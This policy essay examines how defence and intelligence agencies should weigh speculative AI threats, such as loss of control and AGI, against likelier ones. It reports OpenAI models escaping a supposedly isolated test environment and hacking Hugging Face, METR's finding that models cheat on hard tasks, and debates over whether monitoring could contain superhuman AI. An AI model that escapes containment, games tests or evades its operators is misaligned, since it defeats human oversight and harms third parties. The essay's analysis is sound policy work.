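# How Much Attention Should Defence and Intelligence Agencies Give to Unlikely AI Threats?

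## How security agencies divide their attention

Planning attention is the analyst time, leadership time, intelligence collection and exercises that a defence or intelligence agency gives to a threat. No agency has enough to cover every threat it can think of, so each has to rank them. Ranking is hardest when the harm would be severe but may never happen, and AI now poses many threats of this kind.

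Many AI threats already exist. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) notes in its public Annual Threat Assessment that militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and an agency can assign an analyst to these uses without having to predict future capabilities. The hard cases are speculative capabilities, which are things AI might become able to do but that nobody has demonstrated, and informed people disagree about whether or when they will arrive. One example is reliable tracking of every missile submarine at sea, which would expose the weapons that nuclear states count on to survive a first strike. Another is the ability of an AI system to defeat every human effort to direct, correct or stop it, which specialists call loss of control. A capability is no longer speculative once someone demonstrates it, and AI is advancing fast enough for that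 to happen between one annual review and the next.

### What an agency has to give

The basic unit of attention is the analyst-year, one trained analyst working on one subject for a year. Collection priority determines which subjects come first for satellites, intercept stations and human sources, none of which can cover everything at once. An exercise takes a few days for the people who would have to respond to the event, and months for the people who prepare it. A contingency plan takes less work, but it becomes outdated unless someone keeps revising it. A budget line keeps the work going after the official who asked for it has left.

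The time of a few senior officials and ministers is scarcer than any of these. Agencies can hire more analysts if they have the money, and the time to vet and train them, but they cannot buy more of a minister's time. Paddy McGuinness, Britain's deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026) that he had three powers in the job. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, speak to the Treasury about a department's money, and get the Prime Minister to reprimand a Secretary of State. All three take up senior people's time. McGuinness was also sceptical of adding committees. He said that it is difficult to make even the existing National Security Council structure work, and that extra bodies attached to it become redundant.

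Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the Deputy Prime Minister, told the same session that resilience is often the "poor relation" to immediate crisis response. He said this is partly because ministers can simply note a risk, and it is hard to show afterwards whether anyone acted on it.

### Three ways to set priorities

The United States directs its intelligence agencies through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. The framework began in 2003 as a matrix reviewed every six months, according to an internal notice that appears in The Intercept's *The Matrix is Here* (2018).

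The U.S. Intelligence Community's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive of January 2021, sets out how intelligence priorities are chosen. The President and the national security adviser choose the top tier. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads submit what they want to know. For each topic, a senior expert settles the competing requests and recommends a priority to the Director of National Intelligence, who approves the list. Collection requirements and analysis programmes then carry the framework's codes, so officials can check whether the agencies' work follows the ranking. The results inform budgets, and the director reports on them to the President every year.

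The directive sets priorities by urgency, importance, the value of the intelligence to national interests, and the risk that exposure of the work would bring, but not by how probable a threat is. An improbable but severe threat can therefore rank high if a cabinet secretary wants to know about it, or stay off the list for years if nobody asks. The director can change priorities between reviews when a new issue emerges. Officials can also recommend topics for de-emphasis, so there is at least a way to free resources for new ones.

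The Pentagon has to plan further ahead, because it buys ships and aircraft that will serve for decades. Its planners write a small set of classified scenarios, each a hypothetical war with a particular opponent, place and date. Analysts test the planned force against these scenarios in war games and computer models, and the shortfalls they find are used in budget arguments. The best-known public example is the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, which sized American forces for two large regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model opponents. Planners didn't have to believe that both wars were likely. They choose scenarios that test the force in useful ways, and they examine each one fully, however improbable it may be. Events outside the set get very little attention. The choice of scenarios therefore does much to determine which threats get attention, as a probability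 estimate would in another system, and most of that choice happens out of public view.

Britain estimates the likelihood of risks numerically. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 95 risks, meaning the worst plausible version of the event after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate the chance of that scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, defines this as the chance of the scenario happening at least once within a set period, which is two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change quickly, and five years for everything else.

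The percentage is converted to a likelihood score from 1 to 5. Anything under 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything above 25% scores 5. Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and international order. Panels of outside experts challenge the results, and each risk is plotted on a grid of likelihood against impact.

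This method includes some unlikely disasters, such as a national power outage, which it classes as a low-likelihood, catastrophic risk. But three features make it less suited to more extreme cases. Officials exclude the most extreme versions of each scenario before they score it. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-million event get the same likelihood score. The assessment period is also short, so a danger that could arrive ten years from now is scored as if it could never happen.

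As a partial remedy, the guide recommends preparing for consequences that many risks share. Stockpiles and expert response teams are useful even in emergencies that nobody thought to list. For example, hospitals need the same generators in a power cut whether a storm or an AI system caused it.

### Where AI stands in the public documents

The American threat assessment of March 2026 focuses on direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", but also covers cases where early work might prevent something worse. It cautions against assuming that every problem in the world matters equally to the United States. AI has its own section. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the whole document and notes that the assessment omits disinformation.

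Most of the AI section concerns competition with China, advanced chips and military uses. It says briefly that humans must keep control of the machines and that engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys these applications broadly. It gives no estimate of whether or when AI might match or exceed human experts across most kinds of mental work, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

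In its pages on quantum computing, the U.S. Intelligence Community treats a machine that no country has built, and whose timetable it calls unclear, as a threat to the encryption that protects financial, medical and government data. So U.S. intelligence agencies are willing to consider threats from technology that does not yet exist. Specialists understand this threat well enough to know which codes a quantum computer would break, and they have replacement codes to move to. Few speculative AI capabilities have such clearly identified targets or a defence already available.

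Other parts of the US government have gone further. The House Intelligence Committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster like the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires a yearly review of key guidance across the national security agencies so that it keeps pace with AI. Congress has also told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI futures.

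British documents split AI between several lists. The guide to the register separates acute risks, sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which wear a country down over years. It puts AI among the chronic risks, with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK government assesses these by a separate method instead of the usual scoring, and covers them in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. They still reach the register indirectly, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. The guide gives the example of AI that automates cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

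The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, said that the technology department covers loss-of-control scenarios in its own, separate AI risk register. His colleague Narayan (2026), in another written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, said that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously. In a companion answer, Narayan added that the government is preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress. The government has also set out five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Global Government Forum reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that officials hope all departments will use them as a common baseline for long-term planning.

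This is better than nothing, but it is odd that the guide classifies AI as a chronic risk, because a sudden loss of control would be a discrete emergency, which is how the guide describes an acute risk. A threat listed in a department's own register is not compared with floods and pandemics on the grid that ministers use.

A "Super Intelligence" task force or budget line in an American department is no evidence that anyone there expects a superhuman machine. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. But the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.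 That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, so it would include a program that forecasts demand for spare parts. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella found both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in use on departments' websites.

### What "unlikely" can mean

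Two officials can agree that an AI threat is unlikely but want opposite responses, because "unlikely" can express at least three different beliefs.

One reason a threat can be unlikely is that it will probably never exist. This is usually true of weapons that would need new physics. Waiting does not make such a threat more pressing, and the case for spending time on it has to rest on how bad it would be.

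Someone who calls a threat unlikely may mean only that it is unlikely to happen soon. A river with a one in a hundred chance of a severe flood each year has about a 5% chance of at least one such flood over five years, and about a 40% chance over fifty. On the British scale it would score 3 over the shorter period and 5 over the longer one. Whether a threat like this counts as unlikely therefore depends on the length of the planning period, and one or two years is a poor choice if the defences take ten years to build.

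The third belief is that nobody knows the probability. Britain can give a figure of 5–25% for "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, because there is a record of past pandemics. There is no comparable record of national emergencies in which people lost control of an AI system, so one expert may say 1% and another 20% after looking at the same evidence. Scoring such a threat at under 0.2% because nobody can defend a higher number would treat a lack of knowledge as evidence of safety, and scoring it at 20% because somebody respectable said so would be no better justified.

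### Comparing one threat with another

Even a good probability would not tell an agency how to spend its time. For that it needs three ideas from economics.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one in ten chance of losing a £300 bicycle is an expected loss of £30. Marginal value is the expected loss that the next unit of attention averts. The first smoke alarm in a house, for example, has a much higher marginal value than the sixth. Opportunity cost is what the same attention would have achieved on the best alternative threat. If someone spends a Saturday mending a gate instead of a leaking roof, the opportunity cost is the damage that repairing the roof would have prevented.

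A threat may carry an enormous expected loss and still deserve few analysts if they could do little about it. For a smaller threat that nobody is watching, the first analyst may help a lot and the tenth very little. Moving an analyst to a speculative AI capability also takes them away from other work, perhaps on ransomware gangs or North Korean missiles, where the harm is already happening.

An agency has to decide which speculative AI capabilities deserve attention, how much to give them, and what will get less attention as a result. Advice to take AI seriously, or to stop chasing science fiction, doesn't settle any of these questions.

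## The case for reserving planning time and the case for likelier threats

Nobody has to believe that a speculative AI capability is likely in order to want an agency to plan for it. The usual case for planning has four premises:

1. Security agencies already plan for events that are merely possible, as well as for probable ones.
2. Some AI capabilities could do very large or irreversible harm.
3. Some defences take so long to arrange that nobody can improvise them once the threat appears.
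4. The first few hours of planning are cheap.

If all of this is true, an agency should reserve some planning attention for these capabilities, even if most of its analysts expect them never to arrive.

### Planning for things that may never happen

The claim that agencies already spend time on unlikely threats is the easiest to defend, since the Pentagon's war scenarios and the American concern about quantum computers both support it. Those threats are easier to describe than AGI, but they show that a serious agency can spend time on a threat without first finding it probable.

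Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that presidents seldom choose the focus of their foreign policy. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult form those trends might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could cause an even greater disruption this decade, and they want officials to be ready for it even if those officials doubt the industry's predictions.

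These examples are all surprises that happened. A fair test would also include the worrying trends that came to nothing, and the hours that planning for them would have taken. It is also hard to know how much difference a plan would have made, because a paper on a future crisis helps only if a busy superior acts on it. So the history supports preparing for the worst, but not assuming it will happen.

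*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) addresses the size of the harm. Jim Mitre, a vice-president of the research organisation RAND, which often advises the US government, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of problems he had worked out with Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

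Mitre's five problems differ a lot. AGI might suddenly give one country a *wonder weapon*, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back in kind. It might bring *systemic shifts*, in which many countries acquire AGI and the advantage moves, for example, from forces that hide to forces that find them. It might *empower nonexperts* by coaching them through making a dangerous weapon. It might become an *artificial entity* that acts across the internet outside human control and, in the extreme case, resists being turned off. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might cause *instability*, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, even if the belief is false.

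Most of these problems would fall to people who already have related jobs. Counterterrorism analysts worry about amateurs with weapons, and force planners worry about hiding their own forces and finding the enemy's. The exception is the artificial entity, an AI system that acts for nobody. Intelligence agencies mostly organise themselves around countries, groups and types of weapon, and it fits none of these categories. If an agency does no planning, this is probably the problem that nobody will cover unless it is assigned.

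Mitre gives no probability for any of this. He calls the emergence of AGI plausible and its consequences profound, and concludes that the national security community should plan for it. His argument therefore depends mostly on how severe the harm could be.

Whether a defence can wait until the threat appears depends on the defence. Replacing a country's encryption takes years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of nuclear power: countries that would now like much more of it to limit climate change face decades of work, and wish they had started earlier. (The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities within a few years.)

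A smaller example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment without internet access, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Without human direction, the models found a way out through OpenAI's network and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI help with its defence, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that it couldn't use the leading American models because the Trump administration had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity capabilities. It used Chinese models instead. An arrangement to give victims of an attack emergency access to American models would have taken very little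 to set up, but someone had to think of it before the attack.

Most of the work Mitre recommends is similarly inexpensive. He wants officials to understand the current state of the technology, experiment with military uses of it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. The experiments are the expensive part because they need a lot of computing power, but a handful of analysts could draft the contingency plans and keep them up to date.

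If an agency accepts all four premises, it should give unlikely AI threats some attention, but that could mean one analyst for a month or a new directorate. The premises also don't identify which threats to work on. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI within five years. That is a sensible attitude, but it doesn't help a planner with three analysts decide what to assign them. Progress on one threat could also make another worse, as Mitre warned about his five problems in a talk that NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises. For instance, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon before China does would add to the instability he also fears.

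### The case for likelier threats

People who would rather spend the time elsewhere don't have to think that AI is unimportant. Their case has five premises:

1. Leaders have a fixed number of hours, so time for a speculative threat comes out of time for a real one.
2. Known threats have known remedies, and governments have left many of them undone.
3. The list of possible threats has no end, and people with something to gain promote many of them.
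4. The real contest between countries is over how well they adopt the AI that already exists.
5. Planning for AGI can itself help to start a race.

They conclude that an agency should spend its hours on threats it can already see, at least until someone demonstrates the others.

A minister who spends a morning on an AGI exercise can't spend it on Russia. But most early work on a speculative threat doesn't need a minister, and a crisis that nobody planned for will also take up leaders' time, probably much more of it. The demand on leaders' time is a strong reason not to set up a standing committee of cabinet members, but a weak reason not to assign three analysts and hold a short briefing once a year, although those analysts could also be working on likelier threats.

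One neglected remedy is testing advanced AI systems. CNAS notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for this work, gets about $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about $88 million. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, lists dangers that he thinks deserve more attention than superintelligence: commanders who expect too much of automated systems, governments that stumble into long wars which AI then fails to win, and officers who depend on AI so much that they lose the ability to think without it. He is also more worried about the politics of 2027, including the dangers over Taiwan and Ukraine, than about AGI.

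An agency that ignored these problems to write scenarios about superintelligence would be making a mistake. But the remedies are often held up by something other than a shortage of analysts. CAISI needs money from Congress, and it wouldn't get any more if an intelligence agency stopped thinking about loss of control. There will also always be some known remedy that nobody has carried out, so an agency that had to finish those first could never prepare for anything new. The objection works only where the same people could do either job, which is true of cybersecurity specialists, for example, but much less true of diplomats or budget officials.

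The worry about interested parties deserves more attention than it usually gets. Lindsay points out that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices all gain from stories about AGI, and that both the utopian and the apocalyptic versions help to sell products and policies. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), another CNAS commentary, argues that AI companies gain users, data and revenue by making dramatic predictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a particularly blunt case, in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration. In it he told the president that America must win "the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

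On the other side, RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI also receives outside funding, through gifts from philanthropies, several of which also fund work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND discloses the gifts and states that donors have no influence on its findings.

If people stand to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. After the Hugging Face attack, some people on social media dismissed the story as marketing for OpenAI's models. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved, which makes poor advertising. An agency also doesn't have to rely on the industry's claims, because it can test models itself or ask people with no stake in the outcome.

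The objection that possible threats are endless is harder to answer. If a very bad outcome deserves planning time however improbable it is, then anyone who can imagine a worse one can claim more time. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Supporters of planning need some way to reject such claims. Mitre's list is at least short, and each item describes a mechanism that an analyst could investigate, unlike the claim that "AI might do something terrible".

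The argument about adoption is the most fully developed in print. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, argues that AI will probably spread as electricity and the car engine did. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but engineers improved it for decades before cars became common, and the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose real innovation was in production. On this view, using AI well matters more than being first to AGI, and AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can say what would count as reaching it. The essay recommends training public employees to use AI, modernising government computers and data, and spending billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. It warns that China, which plans to use AI widely across industries by 2027, may get more out of weaker models.

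The essay is persuasive as advice on how to compete with China, but not as a case against contingency planning, because it argues against a national rush to *build* AGI. An analyst who works out what to do if an AI system escapes control isn't taking part in that rush and takes nothing from the procurement budget. Nor does the essay call for officials to stop thinking about AGI. Mitre agrees that adopting a technology well can matter more than inventing it, and bases his problem of systemic shifts on that point.

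Congress evidently saw no conflict. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold reviewed the annual defence act for the 2026 fiscal year for the legal research group LawAI and found that many of its nearly two dozen AI provisions speed up adoption. The same act created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which must formulate policy on advanced AI and AGI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee had to exist by April 2026 and must meet every quarter and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would go further by creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI official, who is also responsible for getting AI into everyday military use.

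The comparison with electricity has another weakness. Slow adoption protects people from sudden change only if those causing the change also have to adopt slowly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, and they are probably the best-known defenders of that view. But in a May 2026 essay they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new tools. A hostile intelligence service can use a new model on the day it gets one.

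### Whether planning feeds a race

Mitre lists instability among his five problems, so supporters of planning already accept part of the last objection. When an American agency prepares for the day China gets AGI, Chinese officials notice the budget, exercises and speeches to Congress that the preparations need. They conclude that Washington expects AGI to be decisive, and they put more money into it. American analysts then report the extra spending as evidence that the original fear was right. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) warned that countries which believe they are in a race will rush to deploy unsafe AI, and endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

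Some of this has already happened, at least in the way people talk. Lawfare quotes an argument that the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", or AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and avoid European-style regulation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real, but he objects that Washington has built its strategy on a single decisive race for AGI. He fears that this strategy could turn out far worse than the threat it was meant to meet.

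Experts disagree about what makes such a race dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views, brought together by RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone disarm a nuclear power, because the attack would be enormously complicated, nobody could rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect systems from networks. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who fear a rival is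 close to a disarming strike may attack first, even if Fearon is right. These arguments all draw on theory and the nuclear age, since no government has yet faced a rival with AGI.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for a Perry World House project, Weisiger (2025) uses the history of war to reach a conclusion close to Fearon's. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with the attacking army cut off, and even the best gamble a cleverer general could have picked would still have been risky. Weisiger thinks military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders believe inflated claims about how quickly it will matter.

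That is usually a reason to worry less about AGI, but it is also a decent argument for giving it some planning time. A president who hears that China is weeks away from a disarming strike needs someone on staff who has already worked out why that probably isn't true. Otherwise, the president may accept whichever claim is made most forcefully. Analysts can do this work quietly and at low cost.

The content of the plan also matters. Mueller sorts the ways to head off a preventive attack into protecting the likely targets, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. A plan to make power stations harder to hack is unlikely to frighten Beijing. A programme to build AGI first, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, very likely would, and a congressional commission on China recommended one in 2024. But military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe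 explain in the same collection, so one government's defensive preparations may look to another like the start of a weapons programme. The objection still counts heavily against large, public AGI programmes, but hardly at all against a small team that works on defence.

### The argument over "speculative risk"

So far the sceptics have argued mainly about how to use scarce time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for caution. They think some risks are speculative in a way that others aren't, and that governments should handle the speculative ones differently. They made this argument in the 2025 essay that gave their newsletter its name, and AI Futures Project quotes the key passages before replying.

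Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, so further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade. They argue that this figure mostly reflects how unpredictably events may unfold, so more observation today wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

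They call a risk speculative when people don't know whether the true risk is zero and research could help them find out. The asteroid was speculative in this sense, but nuclear war isn't. They consider catastrophic misalignment, where a powerful AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They don't trust probability estimates for it because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Instead, they want governments to build resilience by taking steps now to help society cope with unexpected developments. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can have powerful AI.

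One reply from the AI Futures Project is that the distinction does not hold. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. The group accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but sees this as a difference of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take other uncertain harms seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, without demanding a precise model of them.

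The other reply is that the distinction would be a bad guide to policy even if it were sound. At the start of March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other trusted base rates, meaning how often such things had happened before, and doubted that the worst scenarios were likely. People in the second camp could call a pandemic speculative because it still depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. Waiting for proof would have wasted the weeks when preparation helped most.

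The AI Futures Project has the better argument about how to define speculative risks, since no clean line separates them from other risks. But its Covid example is weaker than the group suggests, because pandemics had happened many times before and an AI takeover never has. The group anticipates this objection and answers that people at the time treated the pandemic as speculative anyway. That is a fair point about human behaviour, but it doesn't make the two cases equally uncertain. The group also admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

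The two sides are also closer than their heated exchange suggests. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks, and that this recommendation is its own reading of them. They do recommend resilience and more research. If research can show whether a risk is zero, that is a reason to do it early, and an intelligence agency that researches a risk is already giving it planning attention.

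Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of *AI as Normal Technology* because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. The AI Futures Project rightly objects that nobody can dismiss an arms race while leaving out the military. Defence officials therefore can't rely on the essay as a reason not to worry about what a rival's armed forces might do with AI.

### What has changed since 2025

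Most of the critical essays date from 2025, and parts of them are now out of date. The Foreign Affairs essay on the "AGI delusion" argued that the most advanced models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning and no long-term memory. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes how hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated the July attack on Hugging Face through unauthorised message boards. AI safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that people often dismissed those warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

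A mild version of Mitre's artificial entity has therefore already appeared, but the extreme version hasn't. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaws. In a full loss of control, nobody could do any of that. No country has shown a wonder weapon either. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions Stanford researchers who used AI to help design viruses that attack bacteria, but they were experts, so their work is little evidence of what an amateur could do with the same tools.

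A commentary from the University of Sydney draws much less from the attack, which it blames on OpenAI's poor security. It argues that the models were simply optimising for a test and that the environment meant to contain them had a hole in it. This is a useful correction to talk of machines "going rogue", but it shouldn't reassure a planner. Other companies will leave holes too, and models that exploit them can do damage whatever we call their behaviour. The behaviour isn't rare either. CNAS cites the evaluator METR, which found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of the cases where they completed its hardest tasks.

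Weisiger's essay holds up better. He wrote that even a very capable AI would have no reliable way past an air gap, a complete physical separation between a computer and outside networks. OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they could reach other machines in the company, one of which was connected to the internet. The escape doesn't refute him, but it does show that a system its owners describe as isolated may have no air gap, so an agency that relies on isolation should check for one.

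Lindsay's central claim also still stands, though it now matters less. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area. But an AI system can break into a hospital network without being better than people at everything. The capabilities that should worry a security agency may arrive one at a time, and some may never require AGI in his sense.

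CNAS has published a range of views. In July 2025, a CNAS commentary argued that Washington should stop obsessing over AGI. A CNAS report that November (CNAS, 2025) warned against policies "built solely on speculative fears", but recommended that the government get better at following AI, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. In December, *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), also a CNAS commentary, argued that uncertainty about AGI doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. The July 2026 piece on the Hugging Face attack called it a shift "from theory to reality".

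Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their position and made it more precise in their May 2026 essay. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. They rate a scheme in which companies voluntarily let the government test models before release as not very extreme, and think it could give defenders more time if officials ran it well. They end by warning that governments must invest heavily in resilience or they will have to take harsher and less effective measures later, which supporters of planning could also argue.

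### What both sides accept, and what they don't

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. The five agreed that governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and should watch for rapid progress in secret, which would be dangerous. They would not give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and they would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics in the group, accepted that the world would not be normal at all if "strong AGI" arrived within the next decade, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper.

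An agency can act on most of this without deciding who is right about AGI. It can plan for AI incidents, make sure essential services can keep running if the software they depend on fails, and keep a few people on staff who understand the latest models.

The joint essay also contains some forecasts that all its contributors shared. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By July 2026, however, an AI model had helped to settle an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, as CNAS noted, so an agency that relies on the forecast about scientific discovery should check it again well before 2029.

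The two sides still disagree about whether general resilience is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls on AI systems, such as monitoring them and limiting what they can reach, will remain useful as the systems improve. *AI 2027* predicts that these controls will fail against AI far more capable than people. If this is right, backup generators and well-maintained software will not be enough, and somebody needs to plan specifically for an AI system that is working against its operators. There is also no agreement on how likely any of this is, or on whether quiet defensive planning would stay quiet.

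For an agency with few people to spare, the most important disagreement is probably about warning time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, making progress slow and visible to everyone. An agency that believes this can safely keep its effort small and expand it as signs appear. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research on their own, and much of that could happen inside a company before outsiders know. In that case, the signs might come too late to train analysts or build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

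## Describing the threat and estimating its probability

Nobody can give a useful probability for "AI could bring down the power grid" because it doesn't specify whose AI it is, how it would get into the grid, how large a blackout counts, or by what date. If one analyst says 2% and another says 40%, they may be picturing different events.

An agency can estimate a threat's probability only after naming an actor, a capability, a pathway from the capability to the harm, and a time limit. A hypothetical example is that, within the next year, a hostile government obtains an AI system that can break into a national electricity grid and shut it down without expert help. The government uses it, the defences fail, and millions of people lose power for a week.

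Changing any of the four parts changes the probability. An attack by "anyone at all" is more likely than one by "a hostile government", and an attacker has more chances in ten years than in one. If the AI system acts on nobody's behalf, as OpenAI's models did in July, no government has to obtain it, and the analyst is estimating a different threat. The time limit also lets someone check later how good the estimate was.

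### Starting with the disaster and working back

Analysts are tempted to skip this work for threats they don't believe in. For those cases, *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual for intelligence analysts, recommends a technique called High-Impact/Low-Probability Analysis. It is meant for when everyone is sure that an event is unlikely but few people have thought about its consequences. The fall of the Shah of Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union were once such events.

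The analyst first defines the outcome clearly enough to show why it deserves attention. In the grid example, the outcome is the week without power and the resulting loss of services that depend on electricity, such as water pumping and payments.

Then the analyst assumes the outcome has happened and works out how it could have come about. Each explanation is called a pathway and should be as precise as possible. One pathway to the blackout starts with spies who steal a model from an American company. Another starts with a company that publishes a model without realising what it can do.

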